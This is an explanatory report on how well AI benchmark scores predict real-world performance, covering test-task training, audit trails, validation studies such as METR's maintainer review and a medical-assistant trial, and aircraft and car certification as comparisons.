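Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, studies why benchmarks have helped the field despite these faults. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The main argument in their defence is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if every score is wrong. For example, if faulty items lower every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

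The evidence that model rankings hold up on new data comes largely from ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images to replicate the original one. Classifiers scored lower on the new set but stayed in much the same order. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites this study among several in which rankings held up on new data. In other studies, ImageNet rankings also carried over to different image-recognition tests.

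The ImageNet classifiers had mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas language-model developers choose their own training data. Some models are therefore much better prepared for a particular test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such preparation "training on the test task". It includes training a model on multiple-choice questions or choosing training data that raises benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, it can happen without the model seeing any test items, and the researchers do not consider it cheating.

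"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

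To test whether practice explained the newer models' leads, researchers gave practice data only to older models. These models scored 8.6 and 22.3 points higher than the same models without practice, similar to the newer models' original leads. Giving both groups further practice reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and had not simply memorised MMLU. The researchers used HellaSwag, a test of common sense that normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to different endings of a text. In that format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU, the newer models led by 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the researchers scored the answers by probability.

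Unequal preparation changes the ranking of two models when it raises the less able model's score by more than the gap due to ability. Suppose model A would score 70% and model B 66% with equal preparation. If extra practice adds 7 points to B's score, B reaches 73% and overtakes A. If it adds only 3 points, B reaches 69% and stays behind. Closely matched models are therefore the most likely to change places. The exposure effect can reorder models in the same way if some have seen more of the test than others.

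Differences in training for a test can also make one family of models look better than another. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models originally did better on MMLU and GSM8K than Meta's Llama 2 models, while the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. After all three families received the same extra training for these tests, they performed similarly for the amount of computing used to train them.

Zhang and colleagues applied equal preparation to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed with Kendall's τ:

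τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The extra training raised the average rank correlation between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs the same way before the training and 88% afterwards, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But equal practice may hide differences that matter to users. After practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, leaving little variation that could reflect one model being better at medicine and another at mathematics. Scores after practice are useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but a company that will use the model as supplied needs to know how well it performs without that practice.

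The method also has practical limits. The 61 models had at most 14 billion weights, and outsiders cannot fine-tune many of the leading closed models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the result on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on which practice data the tester chooses.

### Publishing an audit trail

To compare two published scores, readers need to know how each was produced. Ganhotra therefore proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. He wants each score to come with:

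- the results of a manual review of the benchmark, including which items the reviewers removed;
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out;
- the steps taken to prevent or detect leaks of the test items;
- the remaining uncertainty;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Developers already disclose some of this in footnotes. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it marked the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a warning that laboratories had found evidence of memorisation. Anthropic reported that its own checks flagged some items in three versions of SWE-bench. Readers can see from such warnings that a score may be too high, but they cannot use them to calculate a more accurate one.

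Ganhotra wants the same rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one Cursor, a maker of programming software, used to promote its Composer 2.5 model. A company could publish the results of its review without revealing the test items, although outsiders would still have to trust the review. The trail would be most useful for comparing two models if it included the run conditions, the number of versions tested and each model's result on every item. Readers could then leave out the faulty items and run a paired test on the rest.

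## Checking scores against performance outside the test

A company may know exactly how a developer obtained a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified and still not know how many of the company's own bugs the model will fix. To find out whether the benchmark has predictive validity for that job, someone has to compare benchmark scores with an outside criterion, a measure of performance taken outside the benchmark. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, point out that researchers rarely make this comparison.

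### How to validate a benchmark

Suppose a software company wants to know whether SWE-bench Verified can help it choose a model. It would take four steps:

1. Choose the criterion. The company might use the share of its bug reports for which a model writes a fix that its engineers accept.
2. Measure the criterion independently. The engineers should judge the fixes without knowing which model wrote them or how it scored on the benchmark.
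3. Estimate the relation. With results for several models, the company can fit a line that gives the expected acceptance rate for each benchmark score.
4. Test the line on new models, because a line can fit the models used to draw it and still fail on the next one.

If the line is

acceptance rate = 0.8 × benchmark score − 20

then a new model that scores 85% should have 48% of its fixes accepted. If the engineers accept only 30%, the company should stop relying on the line.

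### Why a correlation across models can mislead

Benchmark scores can correlate closely with job performance even when they are useless for choosing between two similar models. The table shows six invented models.

| Model | Benchmark score | Success at the job |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30% | 14% |
| Small B | 36% | 10% |
| Medium A | 55% | 34% |
| Medium B | 61% | 30% |
| Large A | 80% | 54% |
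| Large B | 86% | 50% |

The correlation is 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but it arises entirely because larger models do better at both the benchmark and the job. In each pair of same-size models, the one with the higher benchmark score does worse at the job, so a buyer who used the scores to choose between the two large models would pick the wrong one.

A correlation also does not measure how often models succeed at the job. If every model's success rate at the job were exactly 40 points below its benchmark score, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone who took the score as a success rate would overestimate the model's success by 40 points.

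### The general factor and the structured capabilities model

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Factor analysis, a method used in psychology, often attributes most of the variation in scores to one general factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found such a factor after giving models equal practice. Kearns used factor analysis on results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and found a general factor that mostly reflected model size.

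An ordinary factor model explains each score like this:

score = loading × ability + measurement error

The loading is how strongly a task depends on the ability. The formula has no term for size, so the estimate of ability includes the effect of size.

Computer scientists have used a different method, called an observational scaling law, which combines many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict results on a new task. It treats the scores as exact, so faulty items and lucky guesses distort the estimates. The most important of the combined numbers again mostly reflects model size.

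Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and measurement error. In simplified form:

ability = a + b × log(size) + individual difference

score = loading × ability + measurement error

Suppose two language models each have 7 billion weights. If one scores higher on all the logic tasks, Kearns's method attributes the lead to a difference in ability. If it scores higher on only one, the method attributes most of the lead to measurement error or to something peculiar to that task.

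The structured model fitted the data better than the factor model after adjusting for their complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. Its advantage over the observational scaling law was only in predicting scores on other benchmark tasks, so the result does not show that the estimated abilities predict success at a job. The method also requires each language model's size, which the developers of leading closed models usually keep secret.

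The general factor suggests that a model with higher scores will be better at most things, but it does not guarantee that the model will be better at any particular job. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 69% to 60% on a test of business workflows. But Astra rated about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra also took fewer steps per task, averaging 24 against Sol's 45.

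### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified with the decisions that maintainers of real projects make about which changes to merge, or accept into the code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches that models had written for 95 of its items. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

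Maintainers sometimes disagree about whether work is good, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted received an adjusted rate of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the SWE-bench scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. An adjusted rate of 50% could therefore be from about 42% to 62%.

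The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

Models with similar benchmark scores also got different results in the review. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was much worse. The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 with Claude Opus 4, but the number that maintainers would accept barely changed.

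METR also estimated that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference also shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

The study may exaggerate the gap because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, although OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in 49 of the benchmark's items. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 items, and found valid patches for only one item. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient.

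### Whether AI tools save developers time

A company may care less about whether a model can write an acceptable patch alone than about how much time it saves staff. METR measured this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified alone, but the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

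METR (2026) updated this work with early results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, so the trial missed some of the largest savings. METR had also cut pay from $150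 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but their answers can be unreliable. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the slowdown METR measured in the same period, although value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much such impressions had differed from measured results.

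### People using models for medical decisions

Adding a human user can change the result even more in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios describing medical problems they might have at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers.

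The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestions, since the models' replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

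The people without a language model did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The researchers then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people using the models did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

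Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When GPT-4o played the participants, it identified relevant conditions 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients also differed from those that were hard for people.

This is strong evidence that exam scores overstated how much those models helped the public. With only three models, the study cannot show whether people would do better with a model that scores higher on MedQA. The data are from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models, which might ask better questions or give clearer advice.

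The result also depends on who uses the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students may know better which details to report and which suggestions to believe, but the two trials also used different cases, so training may not explain the whole difference.

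### Tests based on paid work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks from paid work and compare a model's output with a professional's. This brings them closer to measuring performance outside the test, although no client or employer depends on the result.

GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional's work in 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%.

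The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Epoch AI reports that the 240 projects cover 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators decide whether each AI system's result is at least as good as the professional's.

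The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported these results in July 2026. The number of projects follows from the percentages.

| Model | Projects done to a professional standard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best model when the test was released | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

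GPT-5.5 equalled professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on one test of paid work and 6.3% on the other. The Remote Labor Index includes many architecture, 3D design, video and audio projects, which require specialised software. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A company needs results for tasks like its own and can't rely on a general claim that a model "does professional work".

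The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, so a buyer cannot assume that a model will manage all the short jobs before any of the long ones.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model. It adjusted this automated judge until its verdicts on four earlier models agreed with the 3.3% success rate the human evaluators had found. The judge then put two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, at 17.9% and 18.8%, between two and three times the human evaluators' figures for those models. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a check on the earlier models alone would have missed the overestimate.

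*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives newer results from Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. The ratings come from comparisons between models, so they do not show how often the leaders would match a professional.

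### Evidence that ability has risen

Scores can rise through contamination or practice for a test, but evidence from outside the tests shows that ability has risen too. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judged the finished work, the best success rate rose more than sixfold in under eight months. Some of the gain may come from better conditions in the latest runs, where a second model criticised each draft and each project had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

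Large real-world projects are another kind of evidence. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The fixes in SWE-bench are much smaller, so no score on that benchmark could have shown that a model was capable of this.

A single success shows that a model can do the task, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would succeed. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. People are also more likely to publicise a success than a failure, so the number of attempts is often unknown.

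The engineer also contributed to the result, and someone who knew less about Bun might have missed mistakes or given worse instructions. A translation is also easier to check than a new program, because the original shows what the translation should do. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to choose a set of projects in advance, record how much help people gave and report every failure.

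### Claims that still need an outside check

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which systems did well on tests but poorly in use. One, a hospital system, missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in its developer's validation. Several of the systems, including this one, were not language models. The cases show that the gap between test results and performance in use can be large, but not how common such gaps are, because the collection includes only failures.

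Many specialist benchmarks compare models with people on test questions rather than on the job itself. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport operations and aviation rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%, while professionals who took an informal quiz at a conference scored about 95%. This comparison shows how well professionals answer such questions, but only a trial with airport staff would show whether a model with a higher score makes fewer mistakes at work.

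The table separates claims that have some outside support from those that the evidence contradicts or has not tested.

| Claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Newer models can complete more freelance projects than older ones. | Supported by human evaluators |
| A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified can write acceptable fixes for 80% of a project's bugs. | Contradicted by METR's review of earlier models |
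| AI tools save experienced developers time. | Slowdown in early 2025; a saving is likely since then, but its size is unknown |
| A model that passes medical exams helps the public assess symptoms. | Contradicted for three models from 2024 |
| Abilities estimated with the structured capabilities model predict success at a job. | Tested only on other benchmark tasks |
| A higher Pre-Flight score means better work in airport operations. | Compared only with an informal quiz |

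Some benchmark designers now grade answers by a standard used outside the test. FrontierCode, a private coding benchmark by the company Cognition, grades each code change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Its scores should be more relevant to a software company, provided that real maintainers agree with the grader, including on patches from models released after the benchmark.

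## How aircraft are tested and certified

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done it in the EU since 2003. This is called type certification because one certificate covers every aircraft built to the same design.

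### From application to certificate

EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides certification into four steps. The US procedure is similar and is set out in *Part 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

First, the authority fixes the rules the aircraft must meet, normally those in force when the maker applies. If the design has a novel feature the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. An application for a large aircraft is valid for five years, unless the authority has agreed to a longer period. A maker that needs more time can get an extension but may have to meet newer rules. For example, if a maker applied in 2026 and received its certificate in 2033, the aircraft would have to meet the rules in force in 2028 or later.

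Second, the maker proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by a flight test, a ground test or a calculation. The authority must accept this plan, and it also decides how closely to check each part of the work.

Third, the maker carries out the tests and analyses, which takes longer than any other step. It must show that the test aircraft matches the design, and may not then change the aircraft before handing it to the FAA for testing unless the FAA agrees. EASA's experts review documents and watch some of the tests, concentrating on the greatest risks.

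Fourth, the authority decides whether to issue the certificate. In the United States, the maker submits the design, test reports and calculations, and certifies that it has complied with the rules. Even if the design meets every specific rule, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. It can, however, accept a design that misses a requirement if something else provides equivalent safety.

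A new version of an existing aircraft needs a new type certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the authority would have to recheck almost everything. Otherwise, the maker can amend the old certificate. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, a version of an aircraft first certified in the 1960s.

### Production and faults in service

A maker also needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft must match the certified design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. US investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Testing the design could not have revealed this fault, because the aircraft did not match the design.

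Once an aircraft is in service, its maker must report certain faults to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them. According to the eCFR, these include faults that cause fires, engine failures or problems with the flight controls. If a design or manufacturing fault makes the aircraft unsafe, the maker must supply the data for an airworthiness directive, which makes the correction compulsory.

Regulators also limit some failure rates in service. Makers of two-engine aircraft approved to fly up to three hours from a suitable airport must help airlines keep the world fleet's average at or below one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. For aircraft approved to fly farther from an airport, the limit is one per 100,000 engine-hours.

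### Three tests and their pass marks

| Test | Conditions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service | The structure holds for at least 3 seconds |
| Evacuation | Full aircraft, near darkness, half the exits | Everyone is on the ground within 90 seconds |
| Stall warning | Aircraft slows by no more than 1 knot per second | The warning starts at least 5 knots or 5% above the stalling speed, whichever is greater |

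The limit load is the greatest load expected in service. Under the strength rules in the eCFR, the structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending and must hold 1.5 times as much for three seconds without breaking. For example, a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must hold 150 tonnes. The manufacturer can rely on calculations alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown such calculations to be reliable. In a 2006 test, an Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 1.5 times the limit load, and Airbus strengthened the design.

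The evacuation rule, reprinted by the regulations website CustomsMobile, also allows a combination of analysis and testing if the FAA finds that it provides equivalent data. *Appendix J to Part 25*, on the same website, gives the conditions for a full demonstration. The light outside may not exceed 0.3 foot-candles, or about 3 lux, before the emergency lights come on. Passengers can use only one exit from each pair. At least 35% of the passengers must be over 50, and three dolls represent infants.

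Real evacuations can be harder than the certification test. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* warns that cabin crew procedures may fail if they assume that one exit in each pair will always work. It also questions how many aircraft would have met the 90-second limit in actual emergencies. A pass shows that people can leave quickly under the test conditions, but they may take longer after a crash.

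The stall test concerns the speed below which the wings no longer produce enough lift. If an aircraft stalls at 120 knots, the warning must start at 126 knots or above. In one version of the test, with ice on the aircraft, the pilot waits at least three seconds after the warning before acting, and must still be able to prevent a stall. This delay represents the time an airline pilot might take to react.

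### Who writes the standards

Regulations often state what an aircraft must achieve and leave the detailed methods to technical standards. Committees at SAE International and RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe draft many of these standards. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 12 staff and about 5,000 experts from nearly 500 member organisations. EUROCAE develops 55% of its work jointly with RTCA and 17% with SAE, which reduces the risk of conflicting standards in Europe and the United States.

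The committees work by consensus, and their standards are not laws. An authority can accept a standard as a means of compliance, which is a recognised way to show that a product meets a rule. A maker may propose another way but has to convince the authority. For example, the FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) describes its guidance as "means, but not the only means" of compliance.

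Many committee members work for companies whose products will have to meet the standard. They know the technology well, but their employers benefit from requirements that are cheap to meet. The authority can reject a standard or accept it only with conditions, which limits this conflict of interest.

### Software and DO-178C

DO-178C is RTCA's standard for aircraft software. EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* identifies ED-12C as its European equivalent. DO-178C deals mainly with how developers plan, write, check and document the software. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and they must account for any code that no requirement explains.

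The amount of evidence required depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The table shows how many objectives developers must meet and how many of these require checking by someone other than the original developer.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independent checks | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
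| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: much higher workload or smaller safety margins | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly higher workload | 26 | 2 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Level B requires tests that produce both outcomes, so one test with both conditions true and another with both false are enough, and the program passes. Level A also requires tests that show each condition changing the result on its own. One of these tests has the aircraft on the ground with its wheels still, and it reveals the mistake because the program wrongly allows reverse thrust.

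Following the DO-178C process makes mistakes less likely, but it does not show how often the software will fail. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any of its levels.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Aviation authorities expect each catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a calculation based on past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to failed systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

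(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

A test cannot realistically demonstrate so low a rate. If a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, its chance of completing n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
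|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours |

One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours continuously, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then fixed the software, the hours flown with the old version might no longer count. The test conditions would also have to match those in service. By the same formula, a language model that passed all 500 items of a benchmark could still fail up to 0.6% of similar items.

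Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines whether better statistics could avoid the problem. It considers reliability growth models, which use the record of failures found and fixed so far to predict how often the software will fail, and finds that they also require far too much testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

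### What analysis and redundancy add

Aircraft makers can calculate the risk of some rare failures by combining the rates of more common ones. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and judge how severe the effects would be. They then use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous outcome back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The failure rates of pumps, sensors and other parts are easier to measure because many aircraft use them for many hours.

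Redundancy means fitting more than one part that can do the same job. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 300,000 failure-free hours would support. If an aircraft has two pumps that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

This result holds only if the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in 100 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft loses both about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as first calculated. Engineers therefore look for shared causes and separate the duplicate parts. Under US rules, no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely it is.

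Redundancy helps less with software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Separate teams can write different versions, but they may make similar mistakes on the hardest parts of the problem. Butler and Finelli therefore rejected the assumption that such versions fail independently.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. Boeing had added the system because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled near a stall.

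Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, although a pilot in one of its own simulator tests in 2012 had taken more than ten. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the sensor failure. The crews in the accidents also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings, so the tests had made the task look easier than it was.

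MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The problem was in the requirements and in the assumptions about pilots, so checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed it.

Delegated approval made the mistake harder to catch. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules, partly because it lacks the staff to check everything. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees per activation instead of 0.6. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

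In-service monitoring also failed to prevent the second crash. After the first, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

Authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to return in November 2020. Its flight-control software, MCAS, now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also complete simulator training. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to check a maker's assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval of critical features. The FAA must also approve the company employees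 who act on the agency's behalf.

### The standard for machine learning

Developers who follow DO-178C can trace code to requirements because people designed the code. A machine-learning model's weights come from training, so nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses this and other gaps in the existing standards.

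A joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, has worked on standards for machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its main standard is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that treats a model and the data processing around it as a single unit. The draft sets requirements for data quality and performance, and it requires more evidence when a failure would be more serious.

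The first edition will cover only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if they do not continue to learn in service. It will also exclude software above level C, so makers could not use it for a model whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. Language models refined by reinforcement learning would fall outside this edition, but the committee plans to cover that technique in the next one. Separate reports will cover information security and how people work with the systems.

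SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from non-members as well. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA is writing its own rules at the same time. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Once SAE and EUROCAE publish their standard, EASA and the FAA will each have to decide whether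 to accept it as a means of compliance.

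## How cars are tested and approved

In European countries and most other large car markets, an authority must approve a new model before it is sold, much as aviation authorities certify a new aircraft. In the United States, each maker certifies that its own cars meet the safety standards. Both systems rely on published tests, and makers have sometimes designed cars to do well on a test without performing as well on the road.

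### Self-certification and type approval

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US safety standards but does not approve cars. Since 1968, it has bought some cars after they go on sale and tested them. If a maker finds that its cars break a standard or have a safety defect, it must tell the agency and the owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA can also order a recall.

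NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* argues that self-certification costs less than government testing and brings new safety technology to market sooner. But people may already be driving a faulty car when someone outside the company first tests it.

US carmakers do not have to run the official tests themselves. NHTSA (2020) explained that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own checks. A carmaker can even use simulations or other evidence to certify a car whose unusual design makes an official test impossible, but it is responsible if the car turns out not to comply.

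Under UN rules, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Governments agree these rules at a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the EU makes many of them compulsory. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 95* (2026), which covers side impacts, for example, the maker submits a representative car to a technical service, an organisation that tests cars for the authority. If the car passes, the authority approves the type, and the maker puts a mark bearing the approving country's number on every car of that type.

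Other countries that apply the regulation generally accept the approval, so carmakers don't have to repeat the test for each market. However, carmakers can choose which country to seek approval in, and they pay the technical services that test their cars. Critics argue that this gives authorities and testers a reason to be lenient.

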